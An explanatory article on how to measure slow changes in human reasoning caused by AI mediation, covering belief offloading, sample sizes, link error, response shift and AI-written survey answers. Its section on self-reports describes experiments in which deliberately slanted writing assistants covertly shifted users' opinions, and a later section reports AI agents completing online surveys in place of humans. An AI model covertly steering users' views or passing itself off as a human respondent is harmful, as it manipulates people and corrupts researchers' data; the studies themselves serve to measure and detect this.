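# Measuring slow changes in human reasoning caused by AI mediation

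## What AI mediation is and what would count as a change in reasoning

AI mediation occurs when an AI system is between a person and the information, text or decision they are working on. Examples include a student reading a chatbot's summary instead of the article and a manager sorting job applicants by a model's scores. Now that people routinely use such systems to read, write and search, psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists have begun to ask whether years of use change how people reason. Any change may well be drift, which is small in any one period but continues in the same direction over many. This makes it hard to notice as it happens and even harder to trace to a cause.

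Whether AI mediation will improve or worsen human reasoning is an open question. In *AI Epistemic Risks*, a review by thirty researchers, Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026) name three ways AI could damage a society's capacity to form accurate beliefs: persuasion, feedback loops between people and AI systems, and cognitive offloading (handing a mental task to a tool). They also hold that AI could improve that capacity to an unprecedented degree, though not by default.

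### An analyst and her assistant

Suppose an analyst writes policy memos for a city's transport department, and her current memo is about whether the city should charge drivers to enter the centre. She asks an AI assistant to find sources, reads its summaries, and has it draft the argument, which she then edits and signs.

The assistant affects her work at each of these steps. Its search results determine which studies she learns about. Its summaries emphasize some findings and omit others. *In the Middle, Not on Top* (2026), a study of AI between patients and their doctors, describes this power as unavoidable in any mediating system, because whatever the system highlights or rephrases can affect what seems important. The assistant's draft orders the argument in a way she might not have chosen. Little of this is visible in the finished memo. Draxler and colleagues, cited in *Standard-Anchored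 Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026), found that writers feel little ownership of AI-generated text but still declare themselves its authors.

The older term "AI-mediated communication" is narrower than AI mediation. *AI-Mediated Communication* (Hancock, Naaman and Levy, 2020) defines it as communication between people in which a computational agent modifies, augments or generates messages on behalf of one of them. This excludes conversations with a voice assistant that represents nobody else, and the algorithms that rank a news feed. AI mediation in the broad sense includes both, since a person's reasoning may change whether or not they are communicating with someone else. Two of the dimensions the paper proposes also apply well to the broad sense. Magnitude is how much the system changes a text, from correcting a spelling to generating the whole text, and autonomy is the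 degree to which the system works without supervision. A survey that asks only whether someone "uses AI" can't distinguish a spell-checked memo from a generated one.

*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) uses "AI mediation" in another sense, to describe an AI that helps a group of people deliberate, as a diplomatic mediator would. This is a special case of a system placed between people and a decision.

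### Four things that may change

Suppose the analyst reasons differently after five years of using the assistant. The change could be in her skill, her habits, her beliefs, or how her beliefs compare with everyone else's.

Skill here means how well she does the task with no AI available. One could test it by giving her a folder of studies and a day to write the memo without an assistant, then having colleagues grade it. Habits are what she tends to do when nothing forces her to: whether she persists with a difficult source, checks a figure against the original table, or considers an alternative explanation before settling on one. Psychologists have long distinguished ability from disposition. *Cognitive reflection vs. calculation in decision making*, a commentary on a widely used reasoning test, explains that people unwilling to think analytically will leave some of their ability unused,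 and that more time and effort won't help those who lack the ability.

In one item from the test, as worded in *Analytic Thinking and Political Orientation in the Corona Crisis* (2021), a postcard and a pen cost 150 cents together, and the postcard costs 100 cents more than the pen. How much is the pen? The answer that comes to mind first is 50 cents, which is wrong because the postcard alone would then cost 150. The correct answer is 25. Most adults can do this sum, so a person who writes 50 has probably not stopped to check. If scores on such items fell over a decade, the cause could be weaker arithmetic or less checking, and the total score alone would not show which.

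The analyst's beliefs, skill and habits can change independently. She may come to favour the charge because she read an accurate summary of a good new study, while her skill and habits stay the same. She may stop checking figures without any change in her skill or opinions. Or the assistant's explanations may improve her skill by teaching her to read a regression table, but leave her no more careful about opening the source.

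Belief diversity is how widely beliefs, or the reasons for them, are spread across a population, so measuring it takes more than one person. Suppose 100 analysts rate their support for the charge from 0 to 10, with 50 at 2 and 50 at 8. The average is 5, and everyone is 3 points away from it. If every analyst moves up by one point, the average rises to 6 and the spread stays at 3. If instead they all move to 5, the average stays the same and the spread falls to zero. A poll that tracked only averages would miss this second shift, even though every analyst had changed her mind. The spread of reasons can shrink even when no rating moves, for instance if all 100 now defend their old positions with the same few studies. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) warns of this kind of narrowing, in the form of "monocultures" that favour certain ways of framing problems and evaluating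 evidence. Such convergence may be a result of learning or a loss of useful variety, depending on what produced it.

### Belief offloading

One way AI mediation can change beliefs is through belief offloading. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) defines this as using an outside resource, intentionally or not, to form, maintain or revise a belief, and treats it as a special case of cognitive offloading. When the analyst looks up the year another city introduced its charge, she offloads memory or search, and the date doesn't commit her to a position. If she instead asks whether her own city should have a charge and adopts the answer, she has offloaded a judgement that will guide what she does next.

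Their definition sets three conditions:

- **Uptake.** The person comes to hold the belief at least partly because of the AI's output. The assistant's draft stresses the burden on poor drivers, say, and the analyst comes to see the charge as unfair.
- **Formation.** She reasons from the belief or acts on it, for example by writing an exemption into the memo.
- **Integration.** The belief lasts and spreads to other settings. Months later she starts a memo on parking fees from the same premise, without consulting the assistant.

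Guingrich and colleagues also distinguish offloading a belief from delegation, which they sum up as "research this; I'll decide". Their example is a newcomer to Cambridge who asks a chatbot where to buy groceries. If she asks which nearby shop offers good quality at good prices, learns that Waitrose is closer but more expensive, and picks the cheaper ALDI, she has offloaded only the search. If she just asks where she should go, follows the suggestion of Waitrose, and over time comes to see herself as a Waitrose sort of person, she has offloaded a belief. The two cases differ largely in whether the shopper or the system supplied the criteria.

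The line is less firm than the example suggests. An analyst who asks only for arguments on both sides is delegating, yet Guingrich and colleagues count it as uptake when the system's framing shapes which considerations strike her as decisive. They add that uptake can occur while the person feels entirely self-directed. The definition is also ambiguous. The paper first presents uptake, formation and integration as jointly necessary, but later allows that the first two may be enough, with integration marking the point at which the belief stabilises. A researcher using the looser reading could look for belief offloading in a single afternoon, while the stricter one requires months of follow-up, and the resulting rates would not be comparable. The paper is conceptual and measures neither rate. It lists as an open question whether any measurable marker predicts that uptake will turn into integration.

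Even uptake, the least demanding condition, involves a causal claim. Saying that the analyst believes the charge is unfair *because of* the assistant implies something about what she would have believed without it.

### The vocabulary of measurement

The counterfactual is what would have happened to the same people without the AI system. Nobody can observe it, since the analyst cannot write her first memo on the charge twice. Researchers approximate it with a control group of otherwise similar people who go without the AI, or without the additional exposure to it. In a randomised trial, they assign people to groups at random. This tends to make the groups similar in every respect, including those no one thought to record, and it works more reliably with larger groups. A baseline is a measurement taken before exposure to AI, or before further exposure, for comparison with later ones.

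With a baseline and a control group, the estimate of the effect is a subtraction:

effect = (change in the AI group) − (change in the control group)

If the AI group's average goes from 50 to 54 points and the control group's from 50 to 53, the estimated effect is 1 point. The AI group would have gained the other 3 points anyway, perhaps because people do better on a test they have seen before. Whether 1 point is a lot depends on the test, so researchers express effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much scores vary between people. On a test with an SD of 10 points, this effect is 0.1 SD. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of that size would move a person from the middle of the population to ahead of about 54 per cent of it.

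*Efficiency Without Cognitive Change* (Benítez, Ceballos and colleagues, 2025) reports a small experiment that includes most of these parts. Thirty adults did eight sessions of puzzles, reading and problem solving over four weeks, with half randomly assigned to use ChatGPT and half to work without it. Before and after the four weeks, everyone took the same four parts of a standard intelligence test without AI. The ChatGPT group was faster or more accurate on several of the practice tasks, but there was no detectable difference between the groups in how much their unaided test scores changed.

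That null result is weak evidence. With fifteen people in each group, chance alone can produce sizeable differences between them. On a separate reasoning test at baseline, the group that was about to receive ChatGPT averaged 44.6 points and the control group 40.9, a difference of roughly 0.4 SD. Benítez and colleagues had also predicted that the AI group would gain no more than the control group, and a small study will seldom contradict such a prediction. The result is compatible with a modest gain in skill, a modest loss, or no change, and four weeks is a short time to look for drift.

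Reliability is the degree to which a measure gives the same result when repeated, provided the thing it measures has not changed. A related property, internal consistency, is the degree to which answers to the different questions on a scale agree with one another in a single sitting. *Analytic Thinking and Political Orientation in the Corona Crisis* reports an internal consistency of 0.53, on an index from 0 to 1, for its six-question scale of open-mindedness. This means that only about half of the variation in people's scores reflected something the questions had in common. Such a scale could be used to compare large groups, but it would be of little use for judging whether one analyst had become less open-minded since last year.

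A measure must also be valid, meaning that it captures what its user intends. A crossword solved with ChatGPT is a valid measure of what the person and ChatGPT achieve together, but not of the person's vocabulary, however consistent the scores are. Benítez and colleagues kept their practice tasks separate from their ability tests for this reason.

### Why a change is not yet a harm

Even if a valid and reliable test showed that analysts check fewer figures by hand than they used to, it would not settle whether the change is regrettable. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026), an essay on software teams, describes handing over a discrete task, such as leaving spelling to a spell-checker, as a rational choice about productivity. It contrasts this with cognitive surrender, a term from Shaw and Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026) for adopting an AI's output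 with minimal scrutiny.

Surrender can raise or lower accuracy, depending on how good the assistant is. Shaw and Nave ran three experiments with a total of 1,372 participants, using reasoning questions of the postcard-and-pen type and an optional chatbot whose accuracy they secretly controlled. In the first experiment, accuracy rose by 25 percentage points over the no-AI condition when the chatbot was right and fell by 15 points when it was wrong. Taken at face value, those figures imply that access to the chatbot raises average accuracy as long as it is right more than 37.5 per cent of the time, the point at which 25 × 0.375 equals 15 × 0.625. This estimate is rough, because people would presumably trust a chatbot less if it were often wrong. Using the chatbot also raised people's confidence, even after errors, so those it misled had less reason to check their answers.

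New habits can also be better than the ones they replace. An analyst who never used to look for objections may start asking the assistant for the strongest case against her draft. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* suggests that AI could coach people to clarify and articulate their own views, which might help less fluent people hold their own in a discussion. A loss of skill matters most when the tool may be unavailable or when people need the skill to notice the tool's mistakes. Shaw and Nave cite reports of such a loss among doctors who perform endoscopies with AI support. Losing the ability to do mental arithmetic may matter very little in an office full of spreadsheets. Test scores alone therefore can't show how much a loss matters, because that depends on what the skill was for.

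### The measurement problem

If AI mediation is changing how people reason, the change in any one year may be only a small fraction of a standard deviation. The tests and questionnaires used to detect it may have errors larger than that, and their scores may come to mean something different as people's ways of working change. Many people began using AI before anyone had taken a baseline. Their schooling, jobs and sources of news have been changing over the same years, so even a clear trend would not show that AI, or one particular system, caused it. Showing that is called attribution, and it needs a counterfactual. This could come from people whom AI has not yet reached, either directly or through colleagues who use it, but they become harder to find each year.

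## How small a yearly change a repeated test can detect

Suppose that people's unaided performance on a reasoning test falls by 0.02 SD a year. After one year, a person who started at the median would score higher than 49.2 per cent of the original population instead of 50 per cent, and after ten years, higher than 42 per cent. Tiny yearly changes, whether losses or gains, can therefore add up to a much larger change over a decade.

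Changes of about this size do occur. In the Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA), the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) tests 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science. The tests ran roughly every three years from 2000 to 2025 and are now moving to a four-year cycle, according to K-12 Dive. The OECD reports that between 2015 and 2025 the average across OECD countries fell by 22 points in mathematics and 28 in reading, and its *The State of Global Education, according to PISA* gives a fall of 7 points in science. The scale's designers aimed for an SD of 100 points, and *PISA analysis*, an online guide to the data, computes SDs of 94 to 101, so the falls average about 0.022, 0.028 and 0.007 SD a year. Reading scores peaked around 2012, so the falls are not evidence about AI, but they make 0.02 SD a year a realistic rate to plan for. The OECD's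 *Student performance in PISA 2025* puts the gain from a year of schooling at about 20 points, though with wide differences between countries, so even a loss of 0.02 SD, or 2 points, a year would amount to about a tenth of a year's schooling each year.

### Why scores move when reasoning does not

A survey draws conclusions about a whole population from the people it tests. The UK government's *PISA 2025 national report for England* uses the term sampling error for the chance that the pupils tested, 5,619 from 183 schools in 2025, do not fully represent all pupils. With a simple random sample of n people, the typical error in the average, called the standard error, is 1/√n SD. For 1,000 people it is 0.032 SD, more than a year and a half of the assumed drift. Sampling whole schools increases the error, because pupils at the same school tend to resemble each other. In the average OECD country,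 about 31 per cent of the variation in science scores lies between schools, so thirty pupils from one school provide less information than thirty from thirty schools.

Retest noise is the chance variation in a person's score that makes a test less than perfectly reliable. A person may misread a question, guess well or feel unmotivated that day. Most of this variation cancels out in the average of a large group, and the OECD's *PISA 2022 Technical Report* (2023) notes that sampling error is generally much larger than measurement error in PISA's group averages.

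Influences that shift everyone's scores in the same direction do not average out. The OECD's *Trends in reading scores over three PISA cycles* reports that pupils who took the PISA reading test in the second hour of the session scored over 10 points lower on average than those who took it in the first, a gap equal to five years of the assumed drift. PISA assigns the order at random, so its comparisons between years remain valid, and the OECD found no sign that fatigue explained the fall in reading scores. But if a smaller survey moved its reasoning test from the start of a session to the end, the effect of tiredness could look like a long-term decline.

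Practice effects are the gains people make on a test they have seen before. Subtracting a control group's change removes them, but a study of a whole population may have no control group. Without one, a practice gain of 0.05 SD would hide two and a half years of the assumed fall.

Dropout can distort the average in either direction, depending on who leaves. Nonparticipation can cause a similar distortion even in a single round of testing. In Scotland, about 80 per cent of sampled pupils took part in PISA 2025, and the Scottish Government's *Programme for International Student Assessment 2025* found that they had slightly higher prior attainment than the full eligible group. A study that follows people for years risks losing participants at every round. If a fifth of participants leave, and they started 0.25 SD below the stayers, the average rises by 0.05 SD although nobody has improved. Comparing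 the stayers with their own baseline fixes this error, but not the one that arises if people leave because their reasoning is changing or because they have stopped enjoying tests without an assistant.

### Minimum detectable change

By convention, researchers accept a 5 per cent risk of declaring a change when there is none, and want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one, which is called the study's power. To meet both targets, the true change must be at least about 2.8 standard errors. An estimate must be 1.96 standard errors from zero to reach statistical significance, and the true change must be another 0.84 beyond that for the estimate to reach it 80 per cent of the time.

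If researchers test a fresh sample of n people at the start and another at the end, both samples contribute error, so in SD units

minimum detectable change = 2.8 × √(2/n)

With 1,000 people tested each time, the smallest change a repeated test can detect is 0.125 standard deviations (SD). At 0.02 SD a year, the population takes about six years to change that much. With 10,000 people each time, the smallest detectable change is 0.04 SD, which takes two years at the same rate.

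A study that stops early will probably miss the decline. After three years the true fall is 0.06 SD, and two samples of 1,000 have only a 27 per cent chance of detecting it. The measured fall must be at least 0.088 SD to be statistically significant, so any study that detects the decline will overestimate it. The published results could therefore be a mixture of null findings and overestimates, even though the same slow drift produced them all.

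Testing a new 1,000 people every year and fitting a straight line through the averages shortens the wait only to between five and six years. Checking for significance after every round also raises the risk of a false positive.

### Link error

The calculation so far assumes that the two tests are equally hard. This is seldom true over several years, because test designers replace questions that have leaked or become outdated. PISA's designers, for example, broadened the 2025 science test to include judging the credibility of scientific information. Statisticians place the two editions on one scale by using questions that appear in both. The uncertainty in this linking is called link error.

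To estimate it, the OECD scores an earlier round twice, once with the original statistical model and once with a model that also uses the newer data. Each country then has two averages for the same pupils and the same answers. If there are G countries, the basic formula is

link error² = (1/G) × Σ (original average − recalculated average)²

If the average scores of four countries shifted by +3, −3, +3 and −3 points, the link error would be 3 points, or 0.03 SD. In practice, the OECD uses a variant of this calculation that stops a few unusual countries from dominating the result.

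PISA's published trends give an upper limit for the error. The average science score fell by 7 points between 2015 and 2025, which the OECD classes as a significant change. The Scottish Government explains that PISA's trend comparisons include link error, and a significant change must be at least 1.96 standard errors. The total standard error in that comparison was therefore at most about 3.6 points, or 0.036 SD. This limit is approximate because the significance test covers only 23 countries, but it suggests that 0.03 SD is a reasonable assumption for a carefully run survey. A new test of reasoning, with fewer shared questions and fewer participants, could easily have a larger error.

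Adding an assumed link error of 0.03 SD changes the formula to

minimum detectable change = 2.8 × √(2/n + 0.03²)

With 10,000 people in each sample, the smallest detectable change more than doubles, from 0.04 to 0.093 SD, and the time needed to detect drift grows from two years to more than four and a half. Even testing an entire country would not bring the smallest detectable change below 2.8 × 0.03 = 0.084 SD, which is over four years of drift. Past a certain point, money is better spent on the shared questions than on more participants.

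### Following the same people

A panel is a study that tests the same people each time. Much of the sampling error in the comparison of two fresh samples comes from differences between the people who happen to be in them, and in a panel those differences largely cancel. How largely depends on the retest correlation r, which is 1 if everyone keeps the same position relative to the others and 0 if the first score says nothing about the second. The formula becomes

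minimum detectable change = 2.8 × √(2 × (1 − r)/n)

With r = 0.8 and 1,000 people, the smallest detectable change is 0.056 SD, which would take just under three years to accumulate. Fresh samples would need 5,000 people each to detect the same change. A noisier measure loses much of this advantage. If r were only 0.5, as it might be for a short questionnaire about open-mindedness, the same panel would need about 4.4 years.

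| Design | Smallest detectable change (SD) | Years at 0.02 SD a year |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh samples of 1,000 | 0.125 | 6.3 |
| Fresh samples of 10,000 | 0.040 | 2.0 |
| Fresh samples of 10,000, link error 0.03 | 0.093 | 4.6 |
| Fresh samples of any size, link error 0.03 | at least 0.084 | at least 4.2 |
| Panel of 1,000, same test | 0.056 | 2.8 |
| Panel of 1,000, new edition, link error 0.03 | 0.101 | 5.0 |

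As the last two rows show, reusing the same questions with a panel avoids link error but can cause practice effects, and writing new questions brings the link error back. Researchers can estimate the practice effect by giving the final test to newcomers as well and subtracting their average from the panel's, but correcting for this estimate removes the panel's advantage. The corrected change equals the newcomers' average minus the panel's baseline, which compares two different groups of people. A panel keeps its advantage only if the practice effect is small, known from other research, or shared with a control group.

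### The shape of the change

All these waiting times assume a constant rate of decline. Suppose three populations each lose 0.02 SD a year for three years. The first keeps declining at that rate. In the second, people lose some skill when they first hand over tasks, but they learn which ones to keep and return to their baseline by year six. In the third, the decline speeds up to 0.05 SD a year after year five, perhaps because too few skilled people remain to teach the others. At year three, all three populations are at −0.06 SD, and no design in the table could tell them apart. By year ten, they are at −0.20, 0 and −0.35 SD, respectively.

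A study with only two rounds can miss how skill changed between them. Testing the adapting population at the start and in year six would show no change, although it had lost skill and regained it. Two rounds can also make an uneven change look steady, as PISA mathematics shows. Up to 2018, the OECD average had never moved by more than four points between consecutive rounds. The OECD reports that it then fell by almost 15 points by 2022, and it fell another 9 by 2025. Averaged over ten years, the 22-point fall since 2015 is 2.2 points a year, which is too fast for the years up to 2018 and too slow for the years after.

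### A model in which knowledge collapses

Theory can help by showing what shapes of change to expect. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026), a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, models a community in which good decisions need two kinds of knowledge. A doctor, for example, needs general knowledge of how a disease works, which the whole profession shares, and knowledge of the particular patient. Working hard on a case teaches her about the patient and adds a little to the shared knowledge. She gets almost none of the benefit of that addition, so it does not affect how hard she works. Accurate AI advice about each patient therefore helps her today but gives her less reason to work hard, so less is added to the shared knowledge. Meanwhile, the existing shared knowledge becomes outdated as the world changes.

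Written compactly, the rule for the stock X from one cohort of decision-makers to the next is

1/(next X) = 1/(X + C) + D

where C is what the present cohort's effort adds and D is how much the world changes in between. Take D = 0.1, with X and C both at 5. Then 1/10 + 0.1 = 1/5, and the stock stays at 5. If AI advice halves C to 2.5, the stock falls to 4.29, then to 4.04, and levels off near 3.90. (These numbers are only an illustration.) In the full model C does not stay at 2.5. General knowledge is what makes facts about a particular case useful, so when the stock shrinks, effort pays less and people make less of it.

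The outcome depends on how strongly effort responds to its reward. Acemoglu and colleagues set the cost of effort e at e^α/α. If α is below 1.25, so that cost rises almost in proportion to effort, a stock of knowledge close to zero shrinks further. The community may then also have a stable high level of knowledge. More accurate AI advice widens the range of starting points from which the stock falls toward zero, and beyond a certain accuracy the stable high level disappears and the stock falls toward zero from any starting point.

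In the model, as long as the AI's accuracy stays fixed, a larger stock now always means a larger stock in the next cohort. Once the stock has fallen from one cohort to the next, it must therefore keep falling, and it could recover only if conditions changed, such as people getting better at sharing what they learn.

The threshold for collapse is a level of AI accuracy, not a date. When accuracy is just past it, a community near its old stable level loses very little knowledge per cohort at first, then loses it faster. A small early decline could therefore end in either levelling off or complete collapse. Effort drops as soon as the AI improves, but the stock of knowledge starts to fall one cohort later, so a measure of habits might give earlier warning than a test of knowledge.

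The model can't be used to estimate how many years this would take, because its unit of time is a cohort. It also concerns a community's shared knowledge, which does not necessarily change along with individual test scores. Its worst outcome depends on assumptions that people may reasonably dispute, above all that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. When Acemoglu and colleagues let AI generate some new knowledge without human effort, some general knowledge remains at the low end point.

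### The exposure changes before the study ends

AI developers now release major new models months apart. At one release every six months, there would be twelve during the six-year wait with samples of 1,000, and five during the shorter wait with a panel. There would be six between PISA rounds three years apart, and eight between rounds four years apart. By the time such a study can detect a change, few participants will still be using the system they used at baseline.

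The result is then an average over many different exposures and may not describe any of them. If early models lowered performance by 0.04 SD a year for three years, and later models raised it by the same amount for the next three because they taught more effectively, the study would show no change. In the collapse model, too, each more accurate release changes the community's trajectory, so the early years don't reliably predict the later ones.

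A larger panel could detect drift sooner. With 10,000 people and a retest correlation of 0.8, the minimum detectable change is 0.018 SD, less than one year of drift, if practice effects and link error are negligible. Extrapolating from ten-minute experiments would be faster still, but it requires assuming how brief effects add up over years. Researchers could also record which systems each participant uses and analyse the groups separately, but this reduces power. Splitting the panel of 1,000 into four groups of 250 doubles the minimum detectable change within each group to 0.112 SD, which brings the wait back up to more than five and a half years.

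## How AI distorts self-reports, surveys and tests

Some measurement errors grow as more people use AI, and a larger sample does not remove them. These errors can arise when people do not notice that they have changed, judge themselves by a new standard, or have an AI write their answers. They can also arise when the same score no longer requires the same ability.

### Opinions that move unnoticed

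Experiments with slanted writing assistants suggest that people's own reports are poor evidence of whether AI has changed their thinking, though asking them is the simplest way to find out. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues had 1,506 people in the United States write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A control group wrote alone. Everyone else saw suggested continuations from GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, whenever they paused, and could accept them word by word. The researchers had instructed the model to argue that social media is good for society in one group and bad in the other, without telling the participants.

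In a survey after the task, 45 per cent of participants with the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of the control group. On the full answer scale, the favourable assistant shifted opinion by 0.22 SD, and the critical assistant shifted it by 0.19 SD in the other direction. On average, participants wrote 63 per cent of their sentences without help and accepted only 11.5 per cent whole from the assistant, so most were not just accepting text to finish sooner. When the assistant argued against a participant's own view, only 30 per cent noticed that it was unbalanced, and about 20 per cent thought it had influenced them. Only 10 per cent noticed the imbalance when it argued for their view.

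*Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two further experiments, with 2,582 participants in total. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the design. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. One group wrote alone, another received AI suggestions that favoured the tests, and a third read the AI's arguments as a list before writing. On a five-point scale, people who received the suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than those who wrote alone. The list had a weaker effect, so the arguments alone do not explain the shift. About 30 per cent of the people who received suggestions accepted none of the suggested words, but their opinions shifted too.

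For the second experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assisted writers moved from this baseline towards the assistant's slant, while the control group did not move. Warning some participants about the bias beforehand did not reduce the shift, and neither did explaining it to others afterwards. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, roughly three-quarters of the assisted participants called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced". Johnson adds in the newsletter essay *AI Can Change Your Mind Without You Noticing* that people whose opinions had moved were no more likely to report being swayed than those whose opinions had not. If that is right, asking people whether AI has changed their minds would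 not help identify those it had changed.

In all these experiments, the researchers slanted the assistant on purpose and measured opinions soon after the writing task. An ordinary assistant may have a much smaller effect, and nobody knows how long the shift lasts. But the surveys detected a change that the participants had missed, because the researchers asked for current opinions and compared them with a control group or a baseline.

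The answer scale also affects which changes a survey can detect. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) asked 304 people to rate their belief in a claim on a slider from 0 to 100 per cent, before and after reading an AI's response. Someone who moves from 90 to 60 per cent still agrees with the claim, so a yes-or-no question would record no change.

### Response shift

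People's ratings of themselves depend on their standards as well as their behaviour. Psychologists call a change in those standards "response shift". Suppose the transport analyst checks eight out of every ten figures in her memos against the source, and rates her carefulness at 7 out of 10. Four years later she checks five, but her colleagues now check three, so she still considers herself careful and gives herself another 7. She would be sincere but mistaken if she said "I think as carefully as before".

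Her self-rating can also be wrong in the opposite direction. If the assistant has taught her to look for badly chosen control groups, she may realise how much she used to miss and lower her rating even though her work has improved.

*Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift* (Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to expect such shifts from sustained AI use. It describes a person and a chatbot as entangled when each keeps adjusting to the other. Her beliefs shape her questions, the chatbot tailors its answers to her, and those answers shape what she asks next. Over many conversations, this may lead to cognitive drift, a gradual change in her beliefs, her confidence and what she accepts as adequate evidence. Behavioural drift, such as verifying less before acting, may follow.

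Lopez-Lopez and colleagues mainly argue that confidence can rise without any gain in reliability. Chatbots produce fluent, coherent and responsive text, which people usually take as a sign of competence, so even accurate answers can inflate someone's sense of understanding. Their framework is conceptual and has no data of its own. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, access to a chatbot raised confidence even after errors. This fits the claim within a single session, but the experiments did not measure the effects of years of use. Lopez-Lopez and colleagues also stress that drift is not inherently harmful, since repeated interaction can help people learn.

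They define "drift" as arising from interaction with an AI system. If a survey showed that people accept weaker evidence each year, that would be drift in the plain sense of a small, steady change, but it would fit their definition only once the change had been attributed to such interaction.

Standards can also spread between people. In one of the framework's examples, a family member's AI-backed certainty about politics leads the rest of the household to verify less. People who never use AI may therefore change their standards too, in which case comparing users with non-users would understate the shift.

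One way around response shift is to compare confidence with accuracy. If analysts are 70 per cent sure of their answers on average and get 70 out of 100 right, their confidence matches their accuracy. If they are later 85 per cent sure and still get 70 right, they have become overconfident by 15 percentage points, even if they feel careful.

Another way to detect a change in people's standards is to have them rate a fictional colleague, described in the same words every year. If the analyst gives a colleague who checks half his figures a 4 in the first year and a 7 in the fifth, her standard has fallen.

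Researchers sometimes ask people to rate their past selves by their present standard instead, but this relies on memory. Jakesch and colleagues asked participants after the task what they had thought before it, and found that the slanted AI assistants had shifted these recollections by 0.14 SD. Current opinions had shifted by about 0.2 SD, so subtracting the remembered opinion from the current one would have missed most of the change.

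### Answers written by AI

Online surveys can reach thousands of people cheaply, but participants can use AI to answer them. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, a review of the evidence, distinguishes full delegation, in which an AI agent completes the survey, from partial mediation, in which a person consults an AI while answering. It puts the reported rate of language model use in text-heavy online tasks at nearly a third.

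Estimates of how often respondents delegate whole surveys to AI agents differ widely. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026) tested 5,200 respondents from ten platforms and detected agents in at most 1 per cent of cases, except on Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks, where the rate was 11 to 16 per cent. The flagged answers on MTurk looked more like the output of scripted bots than of language models. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Chen, Urminsky and colleagues, 2026) found that 6 to 41 per cent of online participants failed its AI tests, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4 per cent of people tested in person.

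Part of the disagreement may come from false alarms. If 2.4 per cent of humans and all agents fail, a failure rate of 6 per cent implies that (6 − 2.4)/(100 − 2.4), or 3.7 per cent, of participants are agents. But people hurrying through a survey at home may fail more often than people in a supervised room. If 5 per cent of them fail, the estimate drops to about 1 per cent, close to the Gordon result. False alarms on that scale could not explain a failure rate of 41 per cent.

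One weakness of the Gordon study is that outsiders cannot check its detector. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that Prolific, a company that recruits survey participants, built the detector and funded the study. In a trial, the detector caught all 125 surveys completed by AI and flagged none of the 124 completed by people, but the trial used only five AI systems and can't show how well the detector would catch others. In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) tried a range of checks on nine agents and found no single check that reliably caught them all. Free-text answers separated the agents from people best. Some of the agents ran on a local computer for little more than the cost of electricity, so the low rates of AI responses on most platforms may not last.

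Partial mediation is harder to detect, because a real person is present throughout. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 participants about drones and privacy in the summer of 2025 and recorded their keystrokes. They flagged anyone who both copied survey text and pasted in text from elsewhere, anyone who pasted something into every open answer, and anyone who admitted using AI. On the same five-minute survey, they flagged 8 per cent of participants on Prolific and 83.7 per cent on MTurk. The Prolific figure is only four people out of 50, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 19 per cent. None of the Prolific participants admitted using AI, although the researchers had promised that the answer would not affect their pay.

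Two human raters also judged the responses and disagreed with the flags for 17 participants. Neither method has a known error rate, because nobody knew who had used AI. Attempts to prevent AI use had mixed results. When Xu and Malkin asked a Prolific group not to use AI, they flagged nobody, but a drop from four people in 50 to none could be chance. When they disabled copying and pasting on MTurk, suspected AI use fell, but 29.4 per cent of participants gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question.

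Even a small share of AI-written answers can hide a slow change in human reasoning. Suppose these answers score 1 SD above the human average on a reasoning test, and their share rises from 2 to 8 per cent between two rounds. This raises the measured average by 0.06 SD, enough to cancel three years of decline at 0.02 SD a year. Scripted bots that answer at random would instead lower the average, which could look like a decline in human reasoning.

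AI-written answers can also distort measures of belief diversity. Answers that Xu and Malkin suspected were written by AI had an average similarity in meaning of 0.54 to one another, on a scale where identical texts score 1. The average for the remaining answers was 0.35. If the share of AI-written answers grew from year to year, beliefs would seem to converge even if nobody had changed their mind.

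### When the same score means something else

A test can mislead even when people take it honestly and without AI. Measurement invariance is the condition that a test score means the same thing at different times or in different groups. A simple model shows how it can fail:

score = intercept + loading × ability + error

Here ability is measured in SDs above or below the baseline average. The intercept is the expected score for someone at that average, the loading is how much the score rises for each SD of ability, and the error is chance variation.

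Take an essay test of reasoning with a loading of 1. Over several years, average ability falls by 0.10 SD. Meanwhile, people have read so many AI drafts that they now open with a clear claim, number their points and concede an objection, all of which the marking scheme rewards. The intercept rises by 0.15 SD, so the average score changes by

0.15 + 1 × (−0.10) = +0.05 SD

The test shows an improvement although ability has declined. The opposite error is equally possible. If markers came to distrust polished prose and marked it down, the intercept would fall, which could hide a real gain in ability.

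Keeping AI out of the exam room does not solve this problem, because people who have picked up AI's style still use it there. Xu and Malkin cite a finding by Yakura and colleagues that people have become more likely to use words that language models use unusually often, such as "delve".

The loading can change too. If every essay follows the same template, markers may struggle to tell strong reasoning from weak. At a loading of 0.6, two people who are 2 SD apart in ability score only 1.2 SD apart, and a fall of 0.10 SD in average ability lowers the average score by 0.06 SD.

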